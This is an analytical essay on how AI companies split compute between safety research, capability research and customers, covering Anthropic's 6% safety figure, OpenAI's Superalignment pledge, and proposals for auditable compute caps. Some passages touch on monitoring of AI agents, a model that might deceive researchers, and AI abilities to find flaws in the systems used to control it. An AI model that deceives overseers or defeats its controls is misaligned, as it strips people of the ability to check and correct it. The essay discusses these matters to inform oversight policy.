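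| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Cost of serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | No estimate | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | No estimate |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | No estimate |

To price most final runs, Denain and Wu start from the number of calculations the training took:

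cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose a run takes 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. It needs about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released about three months later, since companies pay for a model's research before releasing it.

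Epoch AI had better evidence about the computing cluster used for GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI model in the 2024 estimate, than about the number of operations, so it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million, around four fifths of the roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs that year, so the 9.6% figure depends heavily on this one model. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, but final runs would still have taken only about a quarter of research compute, so the conclusion that most research compute went elsewhere looks safe.

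The exact percentages are less certain. Z.ai's spending figure covers only computing services bought from other companies, and adding its own hardware would increase the denominator and lower the 12.3%. MiniMax's figure includes Hailuo, its family of video generators, and leaving out Hailuo's final runs lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%. The 12.2% is somewhat too low because the research compute still includes Hailuo's experiments. The adjustment matters because a better video generator doesn't obviously make any model better at reasoning or coding, so not every final training run is capability research.

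The shares also measure spending, not calculations. Experiments usually use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and lose time to failed jobs. If a final run takes 10% of spending at 35% utilization, and experiments take the other 90% at 15%, the final run performs about 21% of the calculations. A company could correctly quote either 10% or 21% as the final run's share.

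Another oddity is that a training run counts as "final" only if the company decides to release the model. If a company trains a large model and then shelves it, the run counts as exploration, although the same run would have counted as final training if the company had liked the result enough to release it.

The compute used in final training runs is a poor guide even to whether total compute for capability research is rising or falling. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, including experiments.

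Companies behind the frontier might spend relatively less on experiments because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work, but data from three companies isn't enough to tell. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this hypothesis, and Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and MiniMax's doesn't clearly fit either if Hailuo is excluded.

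### Anthropic's figure for safety

None of these estimates separates safety research from the rest. Anthropic published such a breakdown for itself on September 17, 2026, along with measures of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. The 6% figure covers the week of July 13 to 20.

According to IT之家, Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate because it excludes safety classifiers and work that serves both safety and capabilities. Leaving out work that serves both lowers the figure, since that work is partly safety work. But safety classifiers mostly protect people from misuse of existing models, and many analysts wouldn't call running them research.

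Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents is a related borderline case. The company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which its live monitor had blocked about 0.002%. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people read about 50 of those. It is unclear from IT之家's account whether the 6% includes any of this monitoring.

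Anthropic argues that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, which could make safety's share of compute much smaller than its share of researchers. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers who use one unit of compute each and 80 other researchers who use four units each. Safety then has 20% of the researchers but 5.9% of the compute. The argument is plausible, and it fits the study of 477 safety works described earlier, in which fewer than 3% of results needed frontier capabilities or access. But we can't tell from the figures whether safety researchers at Anthropic use little compute because they need little or because they can't get more.

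One week is also a short period for measuring compute use, which is uneven. Suppose safety experiments use 6 units a week and all other research uses 94. If the company then starts a large training run that uses another 50 units a week on newly installed chips, safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, even though safety experiments still use 6 units. A run as long as GPT-4.5's would keep the share down for three to five months. A series of weekly figures would solve much of this problem, and Wheatley reports that Anthropic wants to see how allocation changes over time.

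Press reports interpret a second number in the disclosure, 12%, in two different ways, both arithmetically possible. EconoTimes presents it as the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 presents it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of Anthropic's research overall.

EconoTimes' reading seems slightly more likely, because the outlet reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know the current share. But IT之家 describes the compute figures in more detail, so the question remains open and the 12% is best left out of calculations. The two outlets agree on what the 6% means.

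### How the label changes the share

Anthropic hasn't said how much of its compute went to research that serves both safety and capabilities. If it was 10% of research compute, a number invented here for illustration, safety-only work would still take 6% and everything else 84%.

| Treatment of the 10% that serves both | Safety share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Not safety (Anthropic's method) | 6% | 94% |
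| Half safety | 11% | 89% |
| Safety | 16% | 84% |

So the company could report a safety share of 6% or 16% for the same allocation of compute. The choice of method also affects trends. If work serving both aims grew from 10% to 20% of research compute and safety-only work stayed at 6%, the reported share would stay at 6% under the first method but rise from 16% to 26% under the last.

The remaining 94% is an upper limit on capability research's share of research compute, because it also includes product work and specialized models that may not make frontier models more capable. Even that limit holds only if the other 6% had no effect on capabilities. If research still took 60% of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, as it did in 2025, capability research used at most about 56% of all its compute, and safety-only research used under 4%. The split between research and customers had probably changed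 by then, since demand for Anthropic's models had grown quickly.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to this effort over the next four years.

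Under that wording, OpenAI promised much less than a fifth of its future compute. The pledge covered 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If compute tripled every year, as OpenAI's budget roughly did from 2025 to 2026, the pledged amount would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

The team didn't last long enough to use it. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to 20%.

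In this case, a safety team wanted more compute than it got, which is some evidence that low shares can't all be explained by safety research needing little compute. It doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used for safety overall, since other teams worked on preference learning, testing and misuse. It was never clear whether that work would have counted toward the 20%, and OpenAI published no running total that outsiders could check.

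Anthropic's disclosure at least gives a number, the period it covers and some exclusions. The company describes its measures as prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require a shared method and independent verification. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its internal risk assessors, partly so they can monitor figures like the 6%.

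## How could compute be classified when companies gain from the label?

Once a limit applies to capability research, a company can do more of it by labeling some of it as something else. A definition that works well for statistics may therefore fail when used to enforce a limit. Anthropic was free to choose a conservative method for its 6% safety figure because no limit depended on the result.

Correcting for a classifier's known error rate isn't enough, because the rate can change once a company gains from the label. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of a company's capability compute and never flags other work by mistake. If the company reports a capability share of 20%, the true share is about 21%. Then a 20% limit takes effect, the company starts describing borderline jobs more favorably, and the classifier misses 30%. The company still reports 20%, and an analyst who corrects with the old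 error rate still gets 21%, but the true share is nearly 29%.

Such a rule is needed because of the campaign to pace AI development. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Limiting capability compute is one way to do that, and it requires someone to decide which compute counts.

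### A definition written for a limit

Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of "capabilities activities" for laws or voluntary commitments that would restrict such compute. It has to meet three requirements:

- Substantially restricting these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- That should remain true even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on what the definition covers, even if they disagree about how much a given activity helps capabilities.

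The last requirement is easier to meet than it seems. Two engineers might argue for months about whether a batch of synthetic data improved a model's reasoning, but agree at once that a rule about data generation covers it. The requirement is still demanding. CSET's researchers, who had nothing to gain from either answer, disagreed on a quarter of the safety papers they double-checked.

The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that it would meet all three requirements, but they see two advantages in a narrower definition. Companies could use the compute outside the limit to improve safety, and people outside the companies would still have access to models, which spreads power and lets them learn what the models can do. If the limit covered everything, safety experiments, customer use and training the next model would compete for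 the same chips.

Their definition therefore exempts some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest removing one or both exemptions if the definition proves too hard to apply. Removing the safety exemption would lose much of the first advantage, so the product development exemption looks like the better one to remove.

One good reason to risk counting harmless work as capability research, rather than risk exempting work that speeds up AI, is that companies can move compute into work that is wrongly exempted. Take a company that uses 66 of its 100 units of compute for capability research, under a limit of 20. If the rule wrongly counts 3 units of harmless work, the company loses 3 units of its allowance. But if the rule wrongly exempts an activity that advances capabilities 30% as much per unit of compute as ordinary capability research, the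 company can move the other 46 units there and get the equivalent of about 34 units of capability research instead of 20.

Counting too much work toward the limit could also reduce some safety research, even though the limit is meant to give that research more time. Safety work that counts has to compete with capability research for the allowance, and a company will probably cut whichever earns it less. Dual-use work such as preference learning is most at risk, because a cautious adjudicator would have to count it.

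Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This spares adjudicators many small decisions, but an important idea could come from an experiment too small to count toward the limit.

### From logged jobs to a published share

Dean and Larsen propose a procedure called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures for measuring and checking the shares. Their proposal came out on the same day as Westover and Sheffield's, and the two aren't independent, since Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on their draft. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any given detail.

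A company would begin by logging every job it runs. Each entry would include the type of chip, the chip-hours, the dates and other details that depend on the type of job.

| Type of job | What else the log records |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, amount of text, and whether the text feeds into training |
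| Internal inference | Account, model, amount of text, whether it feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Misuse monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and the jobs it monitors |

The logs would also include transcripts of what models read and wrote, except where the company has agreed not to retain them. The links between jobs may be the most useful part. If an AI agent assigned to test a model's honesty goes on to start a training run, an auditor can trace the run back to the test. These links resemble a chain of citations, but software records them as they happen, so they don't depend on what an author chose to acknowledge.

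The company would next convert time on its different chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose capability research uses 40,000 hours on new chips and everything else uses 60,000 hours on H100s. Capability research accounts for 40% of the raw hours, but 62.5% of the converted hours if each new chip is worth 2.5 H100s, or 57% if each is worth 2. The right ratio depends partly on the job, so a company could choose one that suits it. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

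AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs. The central examples of capability compute are doing experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally for any of these purposes. Research and development counts as capability research unless it has minimal capability externalities.

Capability research is therefore the category for whatever doesn't fit elsewhere, as "general capabilities" was in the LessWrong analysis of conference papers. That made the category's size almost meaningless in the analysis, but a leftover category is useful in a rule because any project a company can't explain counts against its allowance.

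The threshold for capability compute needs more work. Dean and Larsen define capability compute as having "any positive capabilities effects", but their category definitions allow "minimal" externalities in exempt research and rule out only "significant" ones in exempt internal inference. The strictest wording can't be applied literally, because a safety method with no real effect on capabilities would still raise the score on a noisy benchmark about half the time, and would raise at least one of three independent benchmark scores seven times in eight. In the comparison described earlier, PPO slightly raised one small model's average score and slightly lowered another's, so it would get opposite labels for the two models. A workable rule would name the tests and set a minimum effect. Dean and Larsen think the exact line isn't that important, as long as companies can't use exempt compute in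 ways that have large capability externalities.

The company could estimate how much of its compute is idle and then calculate its shares. Dean and Larsen give two invented disclosures as examples, one without a limit and one with capability compute cut to 20%.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% (calculated) |
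| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Non-capability research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability compute is the sum of the top two rows, because customers' conversations can improve the next model. In this example, other customer use, non-capability research and misuse monitoring each grow about 2.7-fold. But a limit on capability compute alone would let a company give all 46 freed percentage points to customers and none to safety research. And if the limit is a share of total compute, a company that doubled its total could also double its capability compute.

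The company would publish a report perhaps every two weeks with the shares, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

A sample of 30 is a fairly strong check. If mislabelled projects use 10% of the exempt compute, 30 independent draws will include at least one 96% of the time. If they use only 1%, a single report will include one 26% of the time, but a year of reports would contain 780 draws and almost certainly include one. The check works only if readers can recognize a mislabelled project from its description, which may be the hardest part.

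The sample gives a less precise estimate of how much compute is mislabelled. If 3 of the 30 projects are mislabelled, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 27% of the exempt compute. In the second disclosure, exempt research uses 11% of all compute, so that range is 0.2% to 3% of the total. The uncertainty would be much larger if companies could exempt half of their research.

Dean and Larsen want these reports to go through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish, then move to financial disclosures or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect that chief executives and boards would then order their own checks to make sure their companies weren't lying.

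A third-party auditor would verify each report. Dean and Larsen accept that a company could still understate its capability research, sometimes without intending to deceive. They argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure.

How good that is depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. Their estimate that a limit would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year assumes a 15% cap. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported capability compute, the true share would be at most about 16%.

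### Three borderline workloads

Some workloads are hard to classify under either definition, and the answer often depends on what a company does with the result. The table applies the principles behind each definition to three hypothetical workloads.

| Workload | Dean and Larsen | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|
| Training an interpretability tool to detect deception | Exempt if the company uses it only for audits, capability research if it also helps train better models | Probably narrow safety work if used only for audits |
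| Generating data for honesty training | Probably capability research, unless the gain in general capabilities is minimal | Possibly narrow safety work, but a doubtful case should count as capability research |
| Tuning a model for a medical product | Exempt if the gain in general capabilities is minimal | Probably narrow product development, unless the work also improves the general model |

An interpretability tool could change class after a company has reported the compute used to train it. Prasad and colleagues used probes as training rewards to make a model hallucinate less. If a company trains a probe for an audit in March and uses it to improve its main model in June, the label in the March report becomes wrong. An auditor could find the connection in the logs, and the company could then correct the report. The correction might not be worth much effort, though, because training a probe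 usually takes little compute.

Honesty data is harder to classify because some examples teach a model to report what it already believes, which needn't make it more capable, while others correct its mistakes, which makes it more accurate. One dataset could contain both. The company could train a model with and without the data and compare their general capabilities, but this would use more compute and wouldn't measure the effect of later using the same data in a stronger model. Under a rule designed to err toward false positives, the data would count as contributing to general capabilities until the company had shown that the general gain was small.

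The medical product's classification depends on how the adjudicator measures general capabilities. Ren and colleagues included medical questions among the 12 benchmarks behind their capabilities score, so tuning a model on medical cases could raise its score without improving its reasoning or coding. An adjudicator who required gains across several subjects would exempt the work, while one who looked only at the combined score might not. If the company later trained its main model on the same cases, that training should count under either measure.

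### Objections and other kinds of limit

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to put it into practice. He distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress. He thinks lasting policy would use all three in sequence. He writes that limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also "seem fairly easy to game".

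Dean and Larsen's assessment of their own basic procedure partly supports him. They propose stricter auditing, which would make the limit harder to cheat but also more intrusive, and so harder to agree to. Leicht gives a good reason to continue anyway. He expects politicians alarmed by the speed of AI to act whether or not a careful method exists. Without one, they might shut down a company, ban new models or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. A definition with known errors would probably do less damage than any of those.

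A different kind of limit restricts which models a company may use in its research. Under a deployment lag, researchers could use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than models of that age. Under a freeze, they couldn't use any model above a chosen capability level. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as about as good as deployment lags or slightly better, though they warn that this judgment could well change. If politics allowed, they would combine caps and lags.

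A lag or freeze on all AI research would avoid the need to separate safety research from capability research. But someone would still have to decide which uses of a new model count as AI research. Using the model to write code for a company's customer app would presumably be allowed, and using it to write the company's training code would not, but many companies keep both kinds of code in the same place and assign the same engineers to them.

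Regulators could also require safety cases, which are arguments that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to stop development until it had addressed their concerns. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects the judgments to be unprincipled and made under heavy pressure to continue development, so that dangerous work gets approved. He also thinks this method could slow development too late, and that it doesn't address dangers such as the theft of a company's algorithms.

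Westover helped write the rival definition, so his preference is unsurprising, but he seems right that safety cases would be harder to judge. An auditor can usually find out what a job did more easily than whether a model is safe. But a company could label all its compute correctly and still build something dangerous within its allowance.

These approaches could also use the same records. Dean and Larsen point out that any proposal that slows AI must either reduce an input, such as compute or labor, or add a safeguard that makes companies use their inputs less efficiently. A rule requiring models to reason in readable text is one such safeguard. To enforce the rule, an auditor would need to know that it covered all the company's relevant compute, including jobs that a safety case might not mention.

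The think tank IFP proposes encouraging companies to move resources out of particular activities in automated AI research once those activities exceed a threshold. The resources would go to new applications and wider use of AI, or to making models safer and society more resilient. Companies would then gain directly from the "safety" label, so the definition of safety research would need to be as hard to game as the definition of capability research.

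Any legal definition also has to remain accurate as the technology changes. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes how training compute became outdated as a proxy for capabilities in the European Union's AI Act. When legislators drafted the act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, and more of it reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also rely heavily on synthetic data, later training for reasoning, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A rule that listed today's capability activities could become outdated in the same way, which is another reason to count research as capability research unless an exemption applies.

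*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five elements Amodei has proposed for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems in a loop), and pacing the frontier. Evaluators with employee-like access could check a disputed label by asking the people who ran the job. Amodei also argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm. If lawmakers adopted that principle, a company could use an exempt label to stay under a compute limit, but not as a defense in court if the exempt work hurt someone.

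## When should these labels change what is funded, published or slowed?

A label should change a decision when the work has a large effect on capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway and that outweighs the safety benefit. Most safety projects probably don't meet that test, though a few projects and publications might. A limit on capability compute depends entirely on the labels.

### Choosing a safety project

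Suppose a researcher is choosing between two safety projects, and the more promising one might also make models more capable. A commenter on LessWrong suggested a rough way to compare the harm from such side effects with the value of the safety work:

harm / value = A × B × C

- A is the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers. The commenter guessed 1% or 10%, depending on the definition of safety.
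- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess was 10%.
- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the good of speeding up safety research by a month. The guess was 10.

If safety researchers are 10% of the field, then in a year they bring capabilities forward by 10% × 10% of a year, or about 3.7 days. With C at 10, the harm from those days cancels the value of 37 days of safety progress, or about 10% of the full year of safety progress the researchers made. If they are only 1% of the field, the side effects cancel 1%.

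The commenter thought that many safety researchers would put B closer to 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work.

| B | Harm as a share of value, A = 1% | Harm as a share of value, A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Counts of papers can help estimate only A. A belongs in the formula because each person matters more in a smaller field, while the side effects of their work stay the same. Safety's share of papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences rose about 25-fold from 2019 to 2026. If the share of researchers rose equally and B and C didn't change, the harm would now be about 25 times as large relative to the value. But getting A wrong by a factor of two changes the answer by only a factor of two, whereas people's guesses about B differ by a factor of 100.

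An average B also hides large differences between projects. Suppose 99 of 100 equally valuable safety projects have no effect on capabilities, and the other has a B of 1,000%. The average is then 10%, as in the original guess. With A at 10%, that one project does ten times as much harm as good, but a funder who applied the average to every project would approve it. Preference learning may be such an outlier, which is partly why people still argue about it. Funders should therefore reserve expert time for the few projects that might have very large effects.

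C depends on how many other useful efforts would lose time if AI arrived sooner. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that safety progress takes time, and that how much time there is still matters if AIs do most of the alignment work. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Other efforts also need time, such as passing laws and building technology to verify how companies use compute. The commenter expected C to rise as the wider world responded to AI. By that reasoning, C should be higher now that legislators and company employees are working on pacing. If C were 100, the original estimate would become 10% to 100%.

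Carlsmith also describes how slowing AI can backfire. It might concentrate power, give ground to authoritarian governments, or let unused advances build up until society has to absorb them quickly. These risks are reasons to choose a lower C.

The commenter's other corrections mostly reduce the estimated side effects. The formula assumes that only capability research brings powerful AI closer, but better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce do so too. If capability research accounts for 30% of the total, the estimate falls to between 0.3% and 3%. The commenter also guessed that avoiding side effects by staying away from 30% of safety topics would be at least two to four times as harmful as scaling back all of them.

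All of this assumes that the safety work is useful. The commenter suspected that many people who call a safety project harmful actually doubt that it helps. Those people should say so, because a project that doesn't improve safety isn't worth funding even if it has no side effects.

### Speeding up capabilities to help alignment

Some safety researchers go further and want to improve particular capabilities. They expect AIs to do much of the alignment research, and they want those AIs to be good at philosophy, strategy and other work that has no known answers to check against before they become much more capable in general. If C is 10, a project that brings alignment research forward by a month is worthwhile if it brings general capabilities forward by less than about three days.

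A critic of this plan argued in 2026 that the same weaknesses hold back both kinds of research. Models reason poorly about messy conceptual questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, so fixing either problem would also help AIs build better AIs. The critic's example was the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get better answers but helped inspire today's reasoning models. The critic also thought trust was a bigger obstacle than skill, because people can't safely hand alignment research to a model that might deceive them, however good it is at philosophy.

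One defender replied that training on a narrow subject usually doesn't improve much else, at least at a small scale. Someone could teach a model a rare language such as Ainu without making it better at designing new models. Companies also train AI research skills directly, using tasks with checkable results, so they would gain little from a dataset of philosophical discussions. The defender was more worried about abilities that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the systems that people use to control AIs.

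The defender's case is stronger for datasets than for new training methods, because other developers can apply a method to whatever they like. The critic accepted that skill at philosophy was less likely than broader reasoning to speed up AI research, and said that examples of narrow gains without a general mechanism would be persuasive. Researchers could look for such examples by comparing models trained with and without the philosophical data. Standard capability benchmarks would not address the defender's main worry, though, because none of them tests whether a model can defeat its controls.

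### Publishing or withholding a result

Publishing a result speeds up other developers only if they can use it and wouldn't have found it soon themselves. Suppose a method would make their progress 5% faster, and they would discover it on their own in six months. Publishing it now brings capabilities forward by 5% of six months, or about nine days. With C at 10, publication would have to produce about three months of safety progress to make up for that. If other developers were only two weeks from finding the method, a week of safety progress would be enough.

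Withholding information has a downside too, because outsiders can't check it. For example, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

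METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. They also can't tell how much Anthropic was protecting the public and how much its own lead, since both aims would justify the same redactions.

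*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) rejects the argument, often made by people who want to publish, that capability researchers already know whatever a safety researcher might say. Capability researchers have thought about these questions for longer, but Cameron D. points out that some questions are "high-surface-area", with many connected parts and so many plausible approaches that even experts are unlikely to have tried them all. For example, two psychologists changed economics by developing prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. Cameron D. is unsure what safety researchers should do about this, and allows that the answer may be nothing.

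Another weakness in the argument for publishing freely is that there is little point in publishing an idea that is wrong or changes nobody's mind, while one good enough to improve forecasts of AI progress may also be good enough for developers to use. The best reply is that a legislator might learn a lot from an explanation that every developer already knows. The benefit to forecasting is also uncertain. *How to talk about reasons why AGI might not be near* suggests that a better model of what AI lacks might not make AGI's arrival much easier to predict, because finding the missing pieces seems to depend more on insight than on steady work.

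Publishing safety work can speed up AI capabilities by a small amount. One commenter thought that a safety evaluation described in GPT-4's system card (OpenAI's report on the model's risks) might have inspired AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue goals on its own. Other people were already building similar tools, so the commenter guessed that the evaluation made them arrive a few weeks earlier at most. By the formula, speeding up all of AI by two weeks would cancel about five months of safety progress, but the early arrival of one type of tool speeds up the whole field by much less.

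### How much a compute limit would slow progress

Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, gives a first estimate of how much a limit on capability compute would slow a company down. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosures, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. If labor and total compute stay the same, the new rate of progress relative to the old one is

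(20 / 66)^0.45 = 0.58

Cutting compute by 70% slows progress by only 42%, so advances that would have taken a year would take about 20 months. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and drop the least useful ones first.

Total compute is unlikely to stay the same. If it doubled every six months, 20% of the new total would equal 66% of the original after about ten months. Progress would then be back at its old rate, though still slower than without the limit. To hold the rate down, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the amount of compute instead.

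Labor might change as well. If AI agents did half of the research labor and had to run on the same limited compute, the formula would give a rate of 46% instead of 58%. But better models could make each researcher more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines the idea that Anthropic's models were as useful as having employees do everything four times faster. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. If it did happen, the formula implies that the company would progress 25% faster under the limit than it did before.

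That result assumes that extra labor can replace missing compute fairly easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Tadepalli's formula and 0 if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the formula becomes

rate = 1 / (0.55 / labor + 0.45 / compute)

where labor, compute and the rate are all relative to their levels before the limit.

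| Elasticity of substitution | Rate under the limit | Rate under the limit with four times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 125% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 62% |
| 0 | 30% | 30% |

If labor and compute substitute poorly, a compute limit slows progress more, and better AI researchers can't undo it. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor would bring the rate back to only 67%. The last row assumes the company started with just enough compute for its researchers. If it had started with twice as much as they could use, the limit would cut the rate to 61% instead of 30%.

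Nobody knows the true elasticity. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree sharply about whether scarce compute would stop AIs from rapidly improving their own software. A regulator could learn a lot from an experiment that gives some research teams much less compute than others.

METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks this estimate understates the role of compute. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that AI's share falls below half once this extra compute is counted. He concludes that the evidence favors limits on research compute.

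Such limits may weaken over time for a different reason. Carlsmith notes that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than access to chips. As algorithms improve, any compute outside the limit can do more, so an error of a few percent in the labels becomes more serious each year.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Limiting capability research doesn't by itself give safety research more resources. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan's model covers a single company during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan defines these two milestones in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*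 (2026).

At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. A regulator then changes these shares to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as permanent loss of human control over AI. It can't take more than a set amount of service from customers (about two months' worth in the main case) or delay any milestone by more than 12 months.

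Three relationships drive the results:

- The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Halving its share cuts the pace to 71% and delays the end of the period by about four months.
- Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies all later risk by e^(−S). Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only a fifth.
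- Half of the risk at full speed comes from time spent at each level of capability and half from each step up. Slowing down gives knowledge more time to grow, but also means more months of exposure.

Taking compute from customers reduces their service during the period but causes no delays. In Gan's main comparison, taking it from capability research lowers the risk by 25% more per unit of compute, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate. However, customers then have to wait longer for better models and for any compute that becomes free when capability research is finished. Which source lowers the risk with less loss to customers therefore depends on whether they can use that freed compute.

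| Source of extra safety compute | Reduction in risk per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use the freed compute | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can't | 0.111 |

The break-even point is when customers receive 63.5% of compute after the period ends. If customers can use more than that, they alone should give up compute. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too. When the regulator can take more service from customers, capability research should bear more of the cut, because each further cut hurts customers more.

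In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moving compute from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the main case, and from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. Safety research should get more of its compute early, since early knowledge reduces more of the risk still to come. Allowing cuts to capability research as well improves the result by less than a percentage point. These figures show what the example's risk judgments imply and aren't estimates of the real danger.

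The model's results depend most on how productive safety research is. If it were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capability research would lose its advantage in reducing risk, because the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra knowledge.

The answer also depends on how much compute goes to capability research. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source of compute when its share exceeds 64%, even if customers could use all the freed compute. Gan argues that Anthropic is past that point, because at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But Gan's upper bound on the customer share ranges from 27% to 38%, so the lower bound on the rest ranges from 62% to 73%. The rest also includes safety research and probably idle chips, so capability research alone could be above or below 64%. How research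 is labelled could therefore determine whether capability research or customers should give up compute.

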